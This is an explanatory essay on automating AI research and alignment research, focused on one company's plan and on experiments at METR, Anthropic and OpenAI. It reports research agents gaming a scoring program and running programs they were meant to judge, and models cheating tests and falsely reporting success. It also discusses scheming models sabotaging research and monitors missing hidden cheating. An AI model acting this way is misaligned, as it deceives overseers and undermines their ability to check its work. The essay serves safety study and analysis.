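AI can speed up research long before it can do a whole project. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment, gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a clear numerical goal, so the result is little evidence of how much AI helps people choose a goal.

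METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

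Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR had unusually deep access, and a doubling was more than its team had expected.

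This partly supports Steinberger. If AI caused more than half of a doubling, it raised the pace by at least 1.5 times. Under Kwa's strict assumption, faster coding alone could have produced that speedup only if coding had been at least a third of the work. Engineering is evidently a large part of AI research. But people at Anthropic still chose the questions and caught mistakes, and the Epoch experiments show what can go wrong when nobody does this.

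### The feedback loop and the supply of chips

Magic's third step depends on a feedback loop in which better models do more research, which leads to still better models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three links: how much useful research labour a better model supplies, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much progress the added effort produces.

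Progress gets faster only if research effort grows more quickly than the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation triples research effort while the next needs twice as much work. The second would take 8 months and the third a little over 5. If effort only doubled while the work tripled, progress would slow down even with automated research, and the second and third generations would take 18 and 27 months.

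The main objection is that experiments need chips as well as researchers. Copies of a model can multiply quickly, but new data centres take much longer, and the copies themselves use chips that could have run experiments. How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. A standard formula from economics makes the difference clear. Let *L* be research labour and *K* be compute for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important:

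Research effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If researchers and compute are fairly good substitutes (ρ = ½), clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing smaller experiments or predicting results. If they are complements (ρ = −1), each is of little use without the other. With compute fixed, effort grows as follows.

| Growth in research labour | Effort if substitutes | Effort if complements |
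|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 1.998 times |

A hundredfold increase in labour therefore multiplies effort by either thirty or slightly less than two, depending on ρ. In the second case, no number of automated researchers could more than double the effort, and the loop would soon stall without more chips. These values of ρ are only illustrations, and the real one might change as labour grows.

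Davidson replies that AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress while the growth of compute has not accelerated. This counts against the strictest version of the objection, in which extra labour achieves nothing unless compute keeps up. Davidson thinks bottlenecks could still appear later, and updated only a little on this link but a lot on how much labour better models supply. An early doubling can't settle the question because, as the table shows, effort nearly doubles even when labour and compute are complements. Even without a runaway loop, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two or three times faster.

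Magic's own methods strengthen the objection. Tricks that help tiny models often fail in large ones, so Magic trains a model at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and at full scale every few months. Small experiments can't replace all of these runs. A thousand automated researchers would produce far more ideas than Magic's chips could test. But Magic's training needs less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. The shortage of chips would matter most if the remaining discoveries only show up at large scale, a possibility that Davidson also raises.

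The loop would then have to lead to AGI, not just better AI researchers. Magic's specialised model would probably have to build a more general successor. Skills don't always improve together. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 overall but trailed it in software. Even so, the rise in completed freelance projects suggests that general competence has been growing along with coding ability, though from a much lower level. A successful automated researcher could also work on any skills still missing, if it could identify them.

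### Magic's goal as a warning sign

Magic's AGI Readiness Policy names AI research as one of four dangers, alongside cyberattacks, models that copy and sustain themselves, and help with biological weapons. Its threshold for AI research is a model that can "effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers". Magic is therefore trying to build a model that its own safety policy treats as dangerous. This is consistent with the policy, which calls for strong protective measures at that point but does not rule the model out. However, Magic will cross the threshold if its plan works, so it can't treat crossing it as an unlikely accident.

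Under the policy, Magic has to develop detailed tests for all four dangers before it deploys a frontier coding model, and scores on coding benchmarks trigger its commitments. Those scores are a sensible early warning, because the evidence so far suggests that models become good at coding before they can run research. They can't show when a model can replace a researcher, so Magic would need a separate test for that. In its December 2025 comparison, METR lists Magic among eight developers with conditions for halting development, but not among the nine with conditions for halting deployment plans or the seven that commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it.

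Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat automated AI research as a danger too. According to METR's comparison, OpenAI has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. The "High" level requires safeguards before deployment, and the "Critical" level also requires them during development. The distinction matters because a laboratory could use an automated researcher internally for months without releasing it. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for machine learning research and counts misalignment as a separate category.

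Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which depends on what happens at the laboratory rather than whether a model can take over a particular job. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the report for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

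Magic's threshold has the same gap. If a model doubled the speed of Magic's research but people still chose the experiments, it would not have replaced any senior researchers, so it might never trigger the policy's requirement for strong safeguards.

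## Automating alignment research, at Magic and at other laboratories

The last step of Magic's plan has to make the models from the earlier steps safe. Magic claims that automated research would "solve alignment more reliably than humans can alone". Magic is comparing this research with people working without AI, so people could still take part in it, and Magic isn't promising that it will succeed. Magic hasn't explained how it would measure reliability on a problem that nobody has solved.

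### What Magic has said about its methods

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Steinberger said that Magic could use an automated engineer to "recursively improve alignment as well as the models themselves". His admittedly idealistic remark about running a million copies of Noam Shazeer is based on the assumption that alignment mainly lacks brilliant researchers. An alignment researcher would find it much harder to prove an idea right than a capability researcher with equally good intuition, who can soon confirm it with a better score.

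Magic named two lines of alignment research in September 2026. One is alignment training "against narrowly elicited latent knowledge". Latent knowledge is information that a model has but does not report. For example, a coding agent might have some internal record that its program passes the tests only through a trick, yet describe the program as finished. This knowledge can be elicited by questioning the model or by reading its internal activity. Magic does not define the phrase, but "narrowly" probably means asking about one specific matter, such as whether the agent cheated. Training could then penalise the model when its behaviour or its report conflicted with the answer. But training against a lie detector can also teach a model to fool the detector.

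The other line of research is training techniques with "robust theoretical properties", which presumably means there is a mathematical argument that, under stated assumptions, the training leads to the intended behaviour. Researchers have tried to find such arguments for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Ideally, honesty would be the winning strategy even when the judge knows less than the debaters. A proof could cover untested situations, but only if its assumptions held for a real model. Magic published no results for either line of research.

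### Why alignment research is hard to check

To automate a job, developers usually need to judge the work, both to train a model and to notice its mistakes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge it. They judge some work by a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they rely on experiments and proofs, and have a good record of telling sound work from bad. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, depends mostly on thinking hard, and experts can disagree about it indefinitely. Capability research is largely of the first two kinds. Alignment research includes plenty of both, but some of it is conceptual.

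Even good experiments leave developers with a difficult judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that developers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster and wait to see what it does. Developers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how much these reveal about the model they care about. Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at such judgements.

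A model that learns from flawed judgements can learn to exploit the flaws, and training for approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. This can happen even if the model has no hidden aims. Models also make mistakes that reviewers would not expect from a person. For instance, one might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures on obvious misbehaviour. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. A scheming model, one that secretly pursued its own goals, could also sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas.

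Correct results can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50 percent at first, and that a scheming model would pass each paper's test half the time, while an honest one would always pass. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The chance of scheming is then about 9 percent:

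(0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) / (1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 0.092

A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this figure. Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are especially likely to share a mistake. Steinberger's million Shazeers would therefore write far more papers than one Shazeer would without giving a million independent opinions.

In most fields, later work exposes errors like these. If a capability team's training run fails, the team can try again. But a flawed safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the flaw. Capability research may also speed up before safety research, because it is easier to check. Carlsmith most fears a scenario in which AI rapidly improves AI while safety still depends on a few slow human researchers. Magic has so far published detailed measurements of pretraining and none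 of alignment, which is consistent with capability research moving first.

### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith takes all of this seriously but still thinks that automation has "a real shot". Carlsmith argues that the first goal should be a system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could solve the whole problem alone, they could also build this system and let it speed up the rest. People should also find it easier to judge work at their own level than superhuman work. But Carlsmith acknowledges that people usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, and may not have good reason to believe the same of a model.

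Carlsmith's most practical suggestion is to automate experimental alignment research first, then use that automated research to find better ways of checking the rest. Suppose physics problems come in three levels of difficulty, and people can grade only the easier two. They could train a model on the easiest problems and test it on the middle level. Good results there would be some evidence about how it would do on the hardest. This fails if the model is deliberately misleading its evaluators, so they would have to rule out scheming first. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, because nobody can directly confirm that good performance carries over to tasks nobody can grade.

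AI could also help people check the work, by debating it or by dividing a hard question into easier ones. Carlsmith doubts that this always works, since a large team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory even if AI systems debated it for them. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods of this kind have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

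A more hopeful argument is that companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem, because they want AI to design products and cure diseases, and that work is often hard to judge too. A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong objects that capability research can always fall back on objective measures such as revenue or chip production, while alignment research has only fallible human judgement. Carlsmith also warns that the solutions might come too late if companies automated AI research before other sciences. Magic intends to automate AI research first, so it can't count on other fields to have solved the problem by then.

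### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested the idea of starting with experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

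(new method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scored 60 percent and the strong model could reach 80 when trained on correct answers, a method that reached 75 would recover 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They worked for 800 hours in total, more than two people could work in a week. The researchers found that checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have.

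The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had foreseen. They had no access to the correct answers, but could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. Some agents changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct answer from the change in score. On a coding task, agents were supposed to judge programs with the weak model's help, but they ran the programs instead. Wen and colleagues tried to fix the loopholes, and the agents found new ones.

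The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another method failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production system, it gained only half a point, which could have been due to chance. They suspected their own implementation was at fault.

The experiment also bears on Steinberger's million copies, since more copies do not automatically produce a wider variety of ideas. The agents did much better when the researchers gave each one a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas.

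In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Methods were scored by how much of the gap between a model's results and perfect results on public tests they closed. Claude closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, and its best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen. On deception in a small model, Claude closed 85 percent on average, compared with 20 percent for six human researchers, though its best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one. The comparison is weak evidence of who is the better researcher, because the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results.

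Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 approaches and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. Its training set had just over 2,000 examples. Of these experiments, this one came closest to Magic's fourth step, because a weaker model largely aligned a stronger one. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive RL on other tasks, the kind of training Magic plans to do next.

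A monitor based on Opus 4.8 found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them because current models tend to reveal plans to cheat in their reasoning, and warns that future models may not do so.

Both experiments had a numerical score, so they support automating the measurable part of alignment research but do not show whether the hardest part can be automated. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck. People would still have to decide whether a high score meant that a model was safe, and Bowkis and colleagues distrust that judgement most.

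Models have done much worse without a score to improve. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The original authors reviewed the results as conference papers and rejected both. Opus 4.8 had solved the engineering problems, but the reviewers criticised the experiments and found nothing new in either paper.

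### How other laboratories plan to do it

Before Steinberger gave his interview, Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, had proposed starting with a system that was good at alignment research. His 2022 post was called "A minimal viable product for alignment". Steinberger's "minimum viable AGI" borrows the same business term, but Steinberger wants to start with a system that is good at software.

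In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety, then joined Anthropic, where he helped run the experiment on weak supervision.

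OpenAI's later targets were for AI research in general. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. OpenAI set the second target for March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had met the first. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* defines the intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures how much the agents worked, not how useful the work was, and OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics.

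People at OpenAI still set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to develop and release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Fortune reported that OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models after an incident. This is stronger evidence than a written threshold that OpenAI will sometimes stop, although a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up an automated researcher.

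Anthropic has started with alignment problems that have clear scores. Its staff design the tests, and a monitoring agent reads each proposed method before Claude runs it. Once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people, the company may want it to align its stronger successors directly. Anthropic's written limit is the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Its two experiments are the most direct evidence for Magic's fourth step from any of the three large laboratories.

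Google DeepMind's 2025 technical plan for AGI safety concentrates on checking AI systems. It calls for "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge an AI system's work, and for monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if a model is still misaligned. The plan describes methods and research directions, but no working automated alignment researcher. Google DeepMind's capability levels for machine learning research are meant to show when stronger protections are needed.

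Magic differs most from these companies on who checks the work. Steinberger wanted code so reliable that nobody would need to review it, while OpenAI and Anthropic still have people assess the results of automated research. These positions are compatible if Magic applies its standard only to software, where tests catch many errors. Magic has not said who would check its automated alignment research, though its revised safety policy may address this.

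### The request for tools to slow down

Carlsmith thinks that automated alignment research will also need time, and that companies may have to hold back capabilities to provide it. Competition makes it hard for any one company to do this. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement about this problem, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark's newsletter reproduces in full. They warn that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

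The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement does not call for a pause. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

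Signatories wanted different things from it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Both comments appear in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication.

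None of the 1,134 signatories on that list gave Magic as their employer, and the 267 who withheld their names still gave their employers. The total later reached at least 1,324, according to the developer Simon Willison, so someone from Magic may have signed afterwards. The absence is weak evidence about Magic's views because the company is very small, although people from other small companies, such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, did sign.

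Magic's work could still affect whether pacing succeeds. If governments tracked AI development by counting chips or spending, a company that could train a strong model for a few million dollars would be much harder to notice.
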